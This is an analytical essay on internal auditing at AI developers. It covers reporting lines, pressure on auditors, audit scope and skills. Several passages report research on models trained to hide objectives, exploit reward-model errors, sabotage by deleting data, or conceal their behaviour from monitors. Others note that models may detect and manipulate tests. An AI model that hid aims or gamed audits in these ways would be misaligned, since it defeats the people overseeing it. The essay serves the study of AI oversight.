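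In the Three Lines Model, a team like this belongs to the second line, because managers decide what to do with its criticism. Under the policy, Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and then collect criticism from colleagues. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for any release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect and remove some of the directors, receive the decision, the report and the criticism only after the two officers have approved the assessment.

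The directors see what the critics wrote, which many boards do not, but only after the executives have decided. However, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if the company believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the dangers already posed by others.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. It also promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. If it finds that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misbehaviour or of speeding up AI research, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating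 AI research. But it conceded that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective, so it wrote a sabotage report on the model anyway. It planned to publish the report shortly after the launch, and gave the Stress-Testing team the passages it withheld from the public.

The later documents are less reassuring. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still considered the overall risk very low, but higher than for earlier models, and thought it would have to speed up its work on safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an apparently more powerful internal model that it did not plan to release. This doesn't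 show that an audit finding kept the model off the market, because companies hold products back for many reasons.

Two other checks in the policy are closer to what the Institute of Internal Auditors would recognise as internal auditing. Anthropic promises that its own staff will regularly review whether it is carrying out the policy, and about once a year it hires an outsider to check whether it kept its main procedural promises. The outsider looks only at procedure, so the company could pass by producing every report on time, even if every report was wrong. The policy does not require the internal reviewers to be independent of the executives who run it, although an internal auditor would want to establish that independence first.

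Schuett described the nearest equivalents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as of 2024. OpenAI had a Preparedness team, responsible only for catastrophic risks, and had announced a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several parts of the company. Google DeepMind had a Responsibility and Safety Council, which mostly looked after the company's AI principles. These bodies also fit the second line because they help manage risk. Schuett was not sure whether either company had a central team responsible for risk as a whole.

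### Testing the auditors

Even with an excellent reporting structure, a developer's auditors may be unable to find faults. The developer can test them by hiding a fault in a model and seeing whether they find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025), describes an exercise at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to pursue a secret aim. Developers often train models using a second program, a reward model, that scores their answers. The researchers taught their model about supposed errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them by giving answers it expected to score well, even where a user would want a different answer. Four teams who did not know about the aim had three days to investigate. Three teams could study the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim by searching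 the data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and examining its internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read the replies, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the aim.

The result supports the argument that employees' access makes their audits better, though four teams are too few to separate the effects of access from those of skill or luck. The teams also knew that the game contained something to find. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and has to decide when to stop looking.

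In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the approach on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The models do not admit to the behaviour when asked directly. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave an AI agent various tools to investigate them. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation.

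The agent's success depended heavily on how the fault got into the model. It did better on models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than on those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself. Further training in not confessing made the audit harder still. Nobody knows in advance how a fault would arise by accident in a commercial model, so an auditor who finds most of the planted faults may do much worse on accidental ones.

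Before releasing a new model, Anthropic conducts an alignment audit, which investigates whether the model has picked up unintended aims or habits. The sabotage report relied on these audits as part of its evidence that the models were safe. To test how far it could trust the audits, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and checked whether the audits exposed them. The sabotage was overt, so catching all three would still leave open whether the auditors could catch a model that did damage rarely and hid the evidence. Under its current policy, Anthropic also plans to test its auditing methods with deliberate attacks, which makes sense for any company that treats a clean audit as evidence.

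### When engineers train against the audit

A close link between auditors and engineers can make the auditors' tests less independent. Suppose the auditors find 50 prompts that get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, and the engineers train the model to refuse them. When the auditors run the 50 prompts again, the model refuses every one. It may have learned to refuse questions about poison in general, or only these 50 and others worded like them. The auditors can't tell which from the second run, because the engineers trained the model on the same prompts. The second run is still a useful check that the training had an effect, but it is no longer an independent test of whether the model is safe.

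If engineers try 20 versions of a model and keep the one with the best audit score, they have selected for whatever the audit measures, including its mistakes, even if they never saw the prompts. People often call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Repetition alone also weakens a test, even if nobody trains on it. Take an audit that correctly fails a flawed model 95 times in 100 and wrongly passes it the other 5. The company submits a flawed model, fails, makes some change that leaves the flaw in place, and submits it again. If each audit is an independent chance, the probability that the flaw survives all ten attempts without ever slipping through is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The probability that at least one of ten submissions passes is therefore

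1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

If errors are independent across runs, an audit with a 5% error rate has roughly a 40% chance of letting the flaw through at least once in ten runs. If the auditors ran identical prompts on an unchanged model that always gave identical answers, the later runs would add nothing to the first and the figure would stay at 5%.

But the error may also go the other way, because engineers learn something from each failed audit about what the auditors look for, and the next version may hide the flaw better even if nobody intends it to. The last column of the table shows the results if the chance of a wrongful pass starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points with each attempt.

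| Submissions | Chance of at least one wrongful pass, error rate fixed at 5% | The same, error rate rising by five points each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 56.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 96.7% |

The five-point rise is arbitrary, and nobody has measured the actual rise. But the example shows that a modest amount of learning from the auditors can make the final pass almost worthless.

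A director can't tell a pass on the tenth attempt from a pass on the first unless someone reports the earlier failures. Suppose one model in five has a flaw, sound models always pass, and each test wrongly passes a flawed model 5% of the time. If the company gets one attempt per model, about 1% of the models that pass are flawed. If it can test a flawed model up to ten times without repairing it, the share rises to about 9%. Auditors can partly address this problem by reporting how many times they tested a model and what changed between attempts. They should also ask for an explanation of how the flaw arose and why the repair removed it, since a better score could have other causes.

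The usual remedy is to hold some tests back. Schuett notes that a separate team may test a model before its release, using prompts that the development team does not have. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind call these tests assurance evaluations. Engineers can still use a different set of tests as much as they like while developing the model.

However, held-out tests also become less useful with repeated use. When a model fails one, its engineers need some information about the failure to fix it. If the auditors share the prompts, they have to replace them with new ones. If they describe only the type of failure ("it gives in when the user claims to be a doctor"), the prompts stay useful for longer, but after several rounds the engineers will have a fair idea of what is in the set. A company could also reserve one set for the final decision. If the model fails then, everyone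 will want to fix it and test it again, and the auditors will need another unused set.

New tests take time to write, and small sets miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, a set of 200 new prompts will miss the fault about 82% of the time. Auditors who trained in the same company and read the same research as the engineers may also write hidden tests that resemble those the engineers already use in development, and an employee who moves between the teams brings knowledge of the tests with them.

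Keeping the prompts secret from the engineers may not be enough if the model can recognise a test, because it might then behave well for the auditors and differently for customers. In its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep the risk from misaligned models low, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

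## Why employees who audit their employer are hard to keep independent

An auditor may correctly identify a fault in a model and still leave it out of the report to the board. The best figures on pressure to do so come from outside AI. Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, surveyed about 500 chief audit executives in North America for the Institute of Internal Auditors' research foundation. According to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015), nearly 55% said they had been told at least once to omit or change an important finding. Just under half had been told to stay out of high-risk areas, and nearly a third had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

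A larger survey, reported in Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* (2016), produced lower figures. Of 10,055 internal auditors of all ranks around the world, 23% said that someone had directed them, at least once in their careers, to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. Another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg suggests that many of those who declined had also come under pressure, and adds the two groups to get 34%, but people can have other reasons for skipping a question. He also thinks this survey corroborates the earlier one, but that overstates their agreement. Even among chief audit executives, who reported the most pressure, the share was 29%, about half the North American figure. Geography explains little of the gap, because answers were similar in most regions. The two surveys worded the question differently, and the auditors themselves judged whether their findings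 were valid or important. Rittenberg says some of the pressure came from honest disagreement about the facts.

Among auditors who described a case in which they were pressured, about three-quarters said the finding would have reflected badly on important managers in the company's operations. Few of the cases involved an executive misusing money. The equivalent in an AI company would be a finding that the evaluation team had underestimated a model, which would embarrass the head of research but would not be an accusation of a crime.

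Rittenberg also asked 2,564 auditors who had felt pressure where it came from. They could name more than one source.

| Source of the pressure | Chief audit executives | Staff auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 38% | 15% |
| Operations managers | 25% | 21% |
| Chief financial officer | 24% | 11% |
| Board of directors | 12% | 7% |
| Audit committee | 6% | 5% |
| The internal audit department itself | 9% | 44% |

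Junior auditors most often named their own department as the source of pressure to change findings. Rittenberg offers some innocent explanations, such as inexperienced staff who raise trivial points or write them up badly. But a chief audit executive under pressure from the chief executive can also pass that pressure down, and the chief audit executive's reporting line to the board does not protect a junior auditor whose own boss wants a finding removed.

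### Appointment, pay and dismissal

A chief audit executive whose job and bonus depend on the chief executive has a reason to soften findings even if no one asks her to. The standard safeguard is for the board to control her appointment and the audit team's budget. Under the IIA's current rules, as summarised in BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024*, the board or its audit committee should also approve the team's charter, which sets out the team's purpose, authority and access. The board should "have a say" in the chief audit executive's performance review, which is weaker than making the decision.

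In practice, executives keep much of this power. In the global survey, the board or its audit committee chose the chief audit executive in 65% of organisations, and management chose in the rest. Boards and managers were about equally likely to be responsible for the chief audit executive's performance review, but in North America managers conducted 61% of these reviews. An audit executive in Zimbabwe told Rittenberg that managers usually write the review and the audit committee usually accepts it. *CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence* found high-quality financial reporting only where the chief executive had no part in appointing the chief audit executive. This is a correlation, and companies that keep the chief executive out of the choice may be better run in other ways.

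An executive who cannot dismiss the auditors may still be able to limit their work by withholding resources. *Internal auditor independence as a situated practice* (Eklöv Alander, 2023) reviews research in which managers who control the audit budget can use it to narrow what the auditors examine. At an AI developer, a protected budget would have to include computing power as well as salaries. If auditors need a thousand hours on scarce chips to repeat a dangerous-capability test, and the head of research allocates the chips, she can prevent the test by giving the next training run priority.

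Rittenberg also asked auditors what had happened to them or their teams when they stood their ground. A third reported being excluded from meetings and 18% reported losing opportunities, but only 1% reported a pay cut. Requiring board approval for dismissals would protect an auditor from the rarer, more drastic kinds of retaliation, but not from colleagues who stop inviting her to meetings about worrying results. The Chartered IIA, the profession's body in the UK and Ireland, recommends that a charter guarantee unrestricted access, but 81% of respondents in the global survey already worked in organisations with an internal audit charter. Rittenberg recalls that Enron had employees sign a code of ethics that its culture contradicted, as happened at Wells Fargo.

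### The scope of the audit

An executive who keeps auditors out of an area doesn't have to suppress findings about it. The executive may say that lawyers are already investigating, or that the team is too busy before a launch. Accountants Daily's *Internal auditors ‘bullied into silence’* quotes an Australian auditor whose senior managers wanted fewer audits each year because they disliked seeing so many unresolved items.

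A board that approves the audit plan can also require anyone who wants to drop an audit to give the board a written reason. It can let the auditors add an audit during the year without management's consent. Managers should still be able to suggest topics, since they often know where the risks are, but Eklöv Alander's review warns against letting them decide how deeply the auditors look.

Auditors also need to control the criteria they apply. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whose ideas Eklöv Alander uses, distinguishes between depending on the people under audit for information and depending on them for the standards and methods used to judge it. Employees often know their company's systems well, which reduces the first kind of dependence. The second kind is harder to escape at an AI developer, because the safety team may have invented the test, chosen the threshold and written the only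 manual on how to interpret the score. Auditors who adopt all three can discover that someone entered a number incorrectly, but not that the test measures the wrong thing.

### The wording of the report

Auditors normally show a draft to the people they have audited, who can correct mistakes but can also bargain over the wording. Suppose a draft states that a filter missed 8% of attacks when the safety framework allows 1%. After two rounds of comments, the sentence might read that the filter "performs well, with room for improvement on some attack types". Each edit may have seemed reasonable, but a director who reads the final report will not know that the filter failed.

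One of the auditors quoted by Accountants Daily described pressure from an executive to change a report even after it was final. Rittenberg told the Journal of Accountancy about company lawyers who wanted to protect an executive, and about pressure to keep findings from certain people so that they could later deny knowing about them.

A company can attach managers' comments to the report instead of merging them into the text. The chief audit executive can send the report to the directors and the managers at the same time, and keep every draft so that the audit committee can see what changed. These measures don't prevent chief audit executives from making edits of their own. For *Internal Audit*, Roussy and Rodrigue (2018) interviewed chief audit executives and experienced auditors about how chief audit executives manage the impression they make in their annual account to the audit committee.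 A chief audit executive may reasonably want directors to think that her team is effective and on good terms with management, and a page of unresolved disputes would suggest otherwise.

Hiring an outside auditor does not solve the problem if the company controls publication. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product, and conflicting reports of the results followed.

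### Auditors who judge their own advice

Auditors often end up reviewing their own work because they gave engineers advice. For example, an engineer asks an auditor how to log suspicious conversations. The auditor suggests a method, and six months later she has to judge whether the logging works. Since a failure would mean her advice was bad, she may test the logging less thoroughly or blame a failure on how the method was implemented.

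In Internal Auditor's *The Quixotic Nature of Independence*, an anonymous auditor describes becoming so involved in her organisation that people came to her for decisions. She did not think she should have turned them away, and she considers independence "a complete illusion". That is one person's opinion, but AI developers should expect their auditors to become involved in the same way. If an auditor knows how to detect a model that hides its abilities, colleagues will soon ask her to help build the detector. The SMACTR procedure even has auditors write some of the missing documents and help plan repairs.

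A cooling-off period would bar auditors from judging work they recently did or advised on. This can leave a small team with too few eligible auditors. If two of a developer's six auditors advised on a filter and a third recently transferred from the team that built it, only three can audit it, and perhaps none of them has worked with filters before. A longer period removes more of the old loyalty but also makes the auditor's knowledge of the system less current. The audit team could record all the advice it gives, so that the chief audit executive can see who has a conflict, and use an outside specialist when every auditor with the right skills has a conflict.

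### Careers, shares and loyalty

Many companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers. A young auditor spends two years there and then moves to a department she may have recently audited. *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground* (Hoos, Messier and colleagues, 2018) studied the effect of this practice on 79 experienced internal auditors. Each auditor read about a large investment on which management and the audit committee disagreed, assessed the risks and made a recommendation. The researchers varied whether internal audit led to a management career and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee.

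When internal audit led to a management career, auditors who reported to management assessed the risks more in line with management's wishes than those who reported to the audit committee. When it did not, risk assessments did not differ significantly by reporting line. Auditors who could expect a management career also recommended the investment more favourably, as management preferred. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management. The experiment therefore supports the concern that career prospects influence auditors, but gives mixed support to the idea that reporting to the board corrects this. It was also a written exercise, in which no auditor risked a real promotion.

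A technical auditor at an AI developer may want her next job to be on the research team whose model she is auditing. The company could require a waiting period before such a move, or let auditors rise in pay and rank without leaving audit.

Owning shares can also discourage auditors from reporting problems. Suppose an auditor holds $2 million in shares and expects the price to fall 5% if she reports a finding that delays a launch. Reporting it would cost her $100,000 on paper, even if her manager is fair and nobody threatens her. The company could pay auditors in cash, or at least keep their bonuses separate from launch dates and the share price. Requiring them to hold shares for longer would give them a reason to care about slow damage to the company, but not about harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for.

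Loyalty is harder to regulate because the people who feel it may not regard it as a bias. *Internal auditors' roles* (Roussy, 2013) analysed 42 long interviews with experienced internal auditors in Quebec's public administration. The auditors saw their main duty as serving the organisation and its top manager, and put that manager ahead of the audit committee. Roussy describes them as helpers and protectors, who sometimes shielded the manager or kept secrets. They still considered themselves independent, in a flexible sense that she calls "grey independence". The interviews show how auditors can sincerely serve management without being ordered to, though public servants in one province may differ from engineers in a private company.

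Ordinary cooperation can have a similar effect. Guénin-Paracini, Malsch and Tremblay (2015) observed auditors at work and interviewed them. The auditors depended on the people under audit to find documents, explain systems and answer questions, so they tried to keep relations friendly. This helped them find errors but could make them less willing to act on what they found. The researchers concluded that formal rules alone cannot secure independence during the work. Eklöv Alander places their study within research on external auditors, who leave when the job is over. The pressure to stay friendly may be greater for in-house auditors, who will need the same engineers' help again and may socialize with them between audits.

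A company can rotate auditors between teams and recruit some from outside, though the new auditors will know the systems less well. Rotation will not help much with a belief that the whole company shares. Employees of an AI developer may think the world is safer if their company builds the most capable models instead of a careless competitor. An auditor who agrees may see a three-month delay to a model as dangerous in itself, and need very strong evidence before recommending one.

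### Confidentiality

If a company rejects an internal auditor's finding, the auditor usually cannot take it outside the company. The IIA's code of ethics, as Rittenberg reprints it, forbids internal auditors from disclosing information without proper authority unless they have a legal or professional duty to do so. It also requires them to disclose all material facts whose omission might distort their reports, but those reports normally go to people inside the organisation. The public may therefore never learn about a finding that the board rejects.

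Companies have good reasons to keep parts of an audit secret, because a report on a frontier model may explain how to defeat its safeguards or where to steal its weights. But a company can protect such details and still disclose the auditor's conclusion. Its charter could allow the chief audit executive to give a regulator the full report, and to tell the public that a control failed without describing the attack. Raji and colleagues also list legal immunity and protection from retaliation among the privileges that auditors may have in other fields.

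Without such a right, an auditor's last option is often to resign. Rittenberg advised auditors to be prepared to leave if their employer compromises or disregards their professional ethics. But if an auditor who resigns is still bound by secrecy, outsiders don't learn why the auditor left.

### Independence and competence together

Many of these safeguards involve the board. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied whether auditors who are closer to the board do better work. They used survey answers for the 2009 financial year from 189 heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies, among the largest in the United States. They measured competence by the audit team's average hourly cost, assuming that better auditors cost more. They measured independence mainly by comparing the audit committee's influence over the team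 with management's. They treated abnormal accruals as a sign of poor financial reporting. These are accounting adjustments to profit that a company's ordinary business does not explain and that managers may have used to manipulate the figures.

Abbott and colleagues concluded that internal auditors improve financial reporting only if they are both competent and independent. A competent team under management's control may see the problem and keep quiet, while an independent team without the skills has nothing to report. A simple way to express this is to multiply two chances:

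chance that the board learns of a fault = chance that the auditors find it × chance that they report it once found

Suppose, as an invented example, that both chances are 30%, so the board learns of 9% of faults. If the company raises only one chance to 90%, the board learns of 27%. If it raises both to 90%, the board learns of 81%. Abbott and colleagues found a starker result than this example, with no reliable benefit from either quality without the other.

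They also explain why they did not simply ask whether the auditors reported to the audit committee. In an earlier survey by three of the same researchers, 96% of audit heads agreed that they reported to it. Because nearly every company has this reporting line, it cannot show which teams are really independent, and it may be ceremonial.

The results apply only partly to AI companies. The motives should be similar, because AI developers also have executives who dislike bad news and auditors who want promotion. But an internal auditor at a large listed company can point to accounting standards, securities laws and outside auditors in an argument. An auditor at an AI developer who thinks a test for dangerous capabilities was too weak has fewer agreed rules to cite, so a manager can more easily treat the finding as opinion. Most in-house teams at AI developers also lack the formal reporting line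 to the board that nearly all of these audit heads had.

Auditors at AI companies may have less to fear from dismissal than a bank auditor in a small town, because their skills are scarce and competitors would like to hire them. This advantage is smaller if they would lose shares by leaving. The survey percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often AI companies suppress findings, but they are reason enough to ask any developer that announces an audit team who appoints its head.

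### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" in 2020, co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. Later that year, they worked with other researchers on a paper about the risks of large language models. Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She set conditions and said she would discuss a leaving date if Google did not meet them.

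In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said she had not resigned and that the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and did not meet the standard for publication. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent to colleagues criticising its diversity efforts.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Google's treatment of Gebru.

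In a 2022 article, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues cite the case as an example of the conflict of interest in audits by a company's own staff. They write that Google dismissed researchers and blocked them from publishing criticism of language models, which later became critical to its product plans. Their account follows Gebru's version of how she left, and Raji had written the audit framework with both women. The later importance of language models suggests that Google had a motive to discourage criticism, but does not show that it acted on that motive.

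The case is weak evidence about internal auditing in the strict sense. The disputed document was a research paper, not an audit report, and both departures also involved conflicts over conduct and how the company treated its staff. There is also no count of the critical papers that Google approved. But by both accounts, managers decided whether employees could publish criticism of a technology in which the company had an interest. A rule requiring the board to approve the dismissal of the chief audit executive would not have covered either woman, since neither held that position. To protect people like them, a company would have to extend its safeguards to the researchers and testers whose work the auditors rely on.

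### The people whom the audit leaves out

Even if the board hires an auditor, she owns no shares, and nobody edits her reports, she may still ignore the people a product harms most, because she measures the product against criteria that the company chose. Raji and colleagues argue that in-house audits start from legal requirements and the company's own principles, and so tend to reflect the concerns of regulators, who can fine the company, and customers, who can stop paying it.

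For example, a police department that buys software may want accurate predictions and a convenient screen. People in the neighbourhoods where officers use the software may expect something different from it, or may not want it at all, but they are not party to the contract. An auditor could correctly report that the product meets every requirement without consulting them. Raji and colleagues describe a similar gap in hate speech moderation, where companies' definitions often differ from the experience of the people under attack. Tools built on those definitions have sometimes censored the users they should have protected.

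Auditors may also prefer questions they can answer with numbers. Raji and colleagues note that critics have accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue of focusing on fairness metrics while drawing attention away from privacy, misinformation, or whether the product works.

Companies could respond by consulting the people affected. "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" recommended an ethics board that includes members of marginalised groups, and Schuett suggests that internal auditors could advise directors on whether the company pays these groups enough attention. Raji and colleagues object that in most such schemes employees still organise the consultation and interpret what people tell them. A stronger arrangement would let outside groups add a question to the audit plan and read the answer, though the company would have to decide which groups qualify.

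This objection rests on examples, and nobody has compared how often in-house and outside auditors omit affected groups. Outsiders omit them too. Raji and colleagues report that the US government's standards institute regularly tested face recognition but failed for years to measure racial differences, until Buolamwini and Gebru's audit drew attention to them. But an outsider can investigate a question the company would never have asked, while an employee usually needs permission to do so. With frontier models, the affected group may be very large, and it can include people who are neither the model's users nor the developer's customers, such as patients at a hospital that attackers shut down with the model's help.

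### A matter of degree, and of who controls the board

Supporters of internal auditing can reply that nobody is perfectly independent, so it is more useful to ask whom an auditor is independent from, and how far. Eklöv Alander's own study supports this. She analysed three years of corporate governance reports from large listed non-financial companies in Sweden and identified four types of internal auditor, ranging from "autarchic" (largely self-governing) to "subservient". Even the subservient auditors, who took direction from those above them, were independent of people lower in the hierarchy. Because she studied companies' descriptions of their auditors rather than the auditors' behaviour, the types are more useful for thinking about independence than for measuring it.

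On this view, a developer can add safeguards one at a time and gain something from each. An auditor who reports to the chief executive can still give an honest opinion of a filter that a junior team built. If she reports to the board, she can also criticise the chief executive. This is a good reply to the claim that all in-house audits are worthless, but it depends on the board wanting to hear the criticism and being strong enough to act on it.

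Some boards do not protect internal auditors from pressure. Rittenberg told the Journal of Accountancy that ineffective audit committees were sometimes to blame for the pressure, and some auditors in his global survey said it came from the board itself. Schuett recalls that some of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. A chief audit executive who relied on those directors for protection would have lost it within days.

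Directors with large shareholdings may have the power to act, but they have the same financial reasons as management to avoid a delay. If they learn that a model's safeguards are inadequate, they have to weigh the certain loss from a delay against a harm that may never happen and that mostly other people would suffer. If they decide against a delay, the auditor's finding changes nothing, even though it reached the board as intended. The company could have the auditor report to a committee of directors who own no shares and whom the investors cannot remove.

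In a founder-controlled company, one person may be able to replace every director. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has long held a majority of the votes at Meta. If such a founder is also the chief executive, requiring board approval to dismiss the internal auditor gives her little protection, because he can choose directors who will approve it. He can change her charter and budget the same way. The evidence on unusual ownership and control is thin. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, a study of Malaysian companies, at first found that better internal auditing went with more abnormal accruals. After excluding companies that outsourced internal audit or had political connections, it found that better auditing went with fewer abnormal accruals, as one would expect. This suggests that internal auditing may work differently in companies with powerful backers,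 although political connections differ from a founder's voting control.

A founder may still want a good audit team, because he cannot inspect every filter himself and his managers have reason to hide their failures from him. Auditors who answer to him could report those failures accurately and get them fixed. They would be much less likely to report that the founder had ignored a warning.

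## Skills, access and the pace of releases

Independence does not ensure that internal auditors will find a fault. Even if the board appoints them, their pay does not depend on launches, and nobody edits their reports, they may lack the skill to find it or access to the evidence, or the model may change before they finish. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, including aviation and medical software. It treats an auditor's capacity (staff and money), competence and access to information as separate from independence.

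### Who can do the work

Schuett thinks that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Internal auditors have mostly worked on finance, and they have no established method for auditing frontier models. Demand for people with both skills is about to rise, because six companies agreed on 3 December to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will all be recruiting from the same small pool during those four weeks, and some may meet the deadline by renaming an existing team.

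The shortage is worst for audits of the models themselves, which need specialists in AI safety. Gomez and colleagues expect auditors of ordinary computer systems to be able to apply much of their skill to logs, access controls and incident response. Audits of governance rely on interviews and documents, as they do in other industries. An auditor from a bank could soon check who approved a release, but would need much longer to determine whether the evaluators had tried hard enough to elicit the model's capabilities.

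Schuett describes two ways to close the skills gap. A company can hire professional auditors and teach them about AI, or teach auditing to people who already work on AI. People from either background could easily miss problems that the other would find. Suppose the evaluation team reports that a model failed 40 of 50 hacking tasks. A former bank auditor asks for the records of all 50 attempts and finds that six are missing. A former AI researcher reads the records and sees that a software tool crashed in many of the failed attempts, so those failures are weak evidence of what the model can do.

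The researcher is also more likely to have worked with the people she audits, and a cooling-off period would keep her away from the systems she knows best. The bank auditor has fewer such ties but has to rely on engineers to explain what a score means. Schuett recommends recruiting both, which seems right, though neither he nor Gomez and colleagues estimate how long the training would take.

A third option is co-sourcing, in which the internal audit function stays in charge of the audit and outside specialists do part of it. Gomez and colleagues compare co-sourcing with a fully in-house team and with outsourcing the whole function, and rate the risks of each arrangement as follows.

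| Arrangement | Doubts about independence | Missing expertise | Leaks of sensitive information | Cost and inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested them at an AI developer. An outside provider knows how to plan and report an audit and has seen how other companies work. But it knows less about the developer's technology, and the developer would have to share sensitive material with it or accept a shallower audit. With co-sourcing, the developer can keep the most sensitive material for its own auditors and bring in specialists for the rest.

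The low cost rating for co-sourcing seems too optimistic. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may duplicate work or disagree about who is responsible for a finding, and each may assume the other is following up on a repair. Co-sourcing also helps with a shortage only if the specialists are available. If six developers want the same few experts before their next launches, some will have to wait or settle for less experienced people.

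A company can change how it staffs internal audit as it grows. The British online bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing, and by 2024 did most of the work itself. Monzo could buy a complete service at the start because many firms already knew how to audit a bank. An AI developer could buy a governance audit in much the same way, but far fewer firms sell audits of AI models. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who calls in specialists as needed. At least one person in the company would then know what earlier specialists had found.

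### How much AI tools can take over

AI tools could help a small audit team do more. Schuett noted in 2024 that internal auditors in other industries already used them. More recent evidence covers only parts of an audit, and much of it comes from AI developers. In 2026 experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent searched models for hidden behaviours that the researchers had planted, and its success depended heavily on how they had done so.

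Auditors could also use a model such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 to look for security holes in the systems that protect a developer's weights. *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that when Anthropic gave the model software with known, unrepaired weaknesses, it found 89.6% of them, up from 78.3% for its predecessor. But Anthropic ran this test itself, the model may have read about some of the weaknesses during training, and the rate doesn't count false alarms.

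Auditors can also collect evidence automatically. In continuous auditing, software constantly tests controls and gathers logs, and people investigate the problems it flags. A program that checked every hour whether the bioweapon filters were running could have caught the fault in Anthropic's contractor chats on the first day, if it had been set up to cover that route to the model. Gomez and colleagues warn that audit teams often lack the technical skills to build and maintain such systems.

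Automation can also create work. If a tool scans a million conversations a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 1,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people.

Auditors who trust an AI tool also assume that it doesn't share their blind spots. Imagine that a human auditor misses 30% of faults and the tool misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss

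0.30 × 0.20 = 6%

of the faults. If the tool misses only faults that the human also misses, 20% get past both. The overlap is probably larger if the people who built the tool also built the model under audit, because they may have overlooked the same kinds of failure twice.

The tool also has to report its findings honestly. According to Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, the model was better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when monitors could not see its reasoning. In Anthropic's view, the model's absolute performance on the new tests of covert action is still low. Auditors who use one Claude model to examine another have to rely on that assessment from the models' own developer.

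Gomez and colleagues mention the risk of an "infinite regress", in which every audit tool needs another audit. Auditors could instead plant faults to measure how many the tool finds, and redo a random sample of its work by hand. Both checks take time from the scarce staff the tool was supposed to relieve.

### Getting access as an employee

Internal auditors are supposed to have free access, but at an AI developer this conflicts with security. A thief could bribe or hack anyone who can copy a model's weights, so companies have good reason to keep most employees from accessing the weights. An executive can also cite security to avoid an embarrassing audit.

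A team inside the company can restrict auditors' access without refusing it outright. A request for logs could wait three weeks for approval. The team might send a summary instead of the logs, choose which incidents to include, or insist that a manager attend every interview. Each step can have an innocent explanation, and the auditors may not know enough about the system to notice what is missing. Schuett also expects some initial distrust of a new audit team, especially at developers where product and safety teams are already divided.

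Gomez and colleagues use a classification by Aidan Homewood and colleagues that distinguishes four kinds of information. Auditors might want to know, for example, whether a developer really checks its models before release.

Structural information includes organisation charts, policies and board minutes. The auditors might learn from these that a safety officer has to approve every release. Procedural information, such as the officer's checklist and the evaluators' instructions, describes how employees are supposed to carry out a policy. The auditors can use both kinds to judge whether the process would work if everyone followed it.

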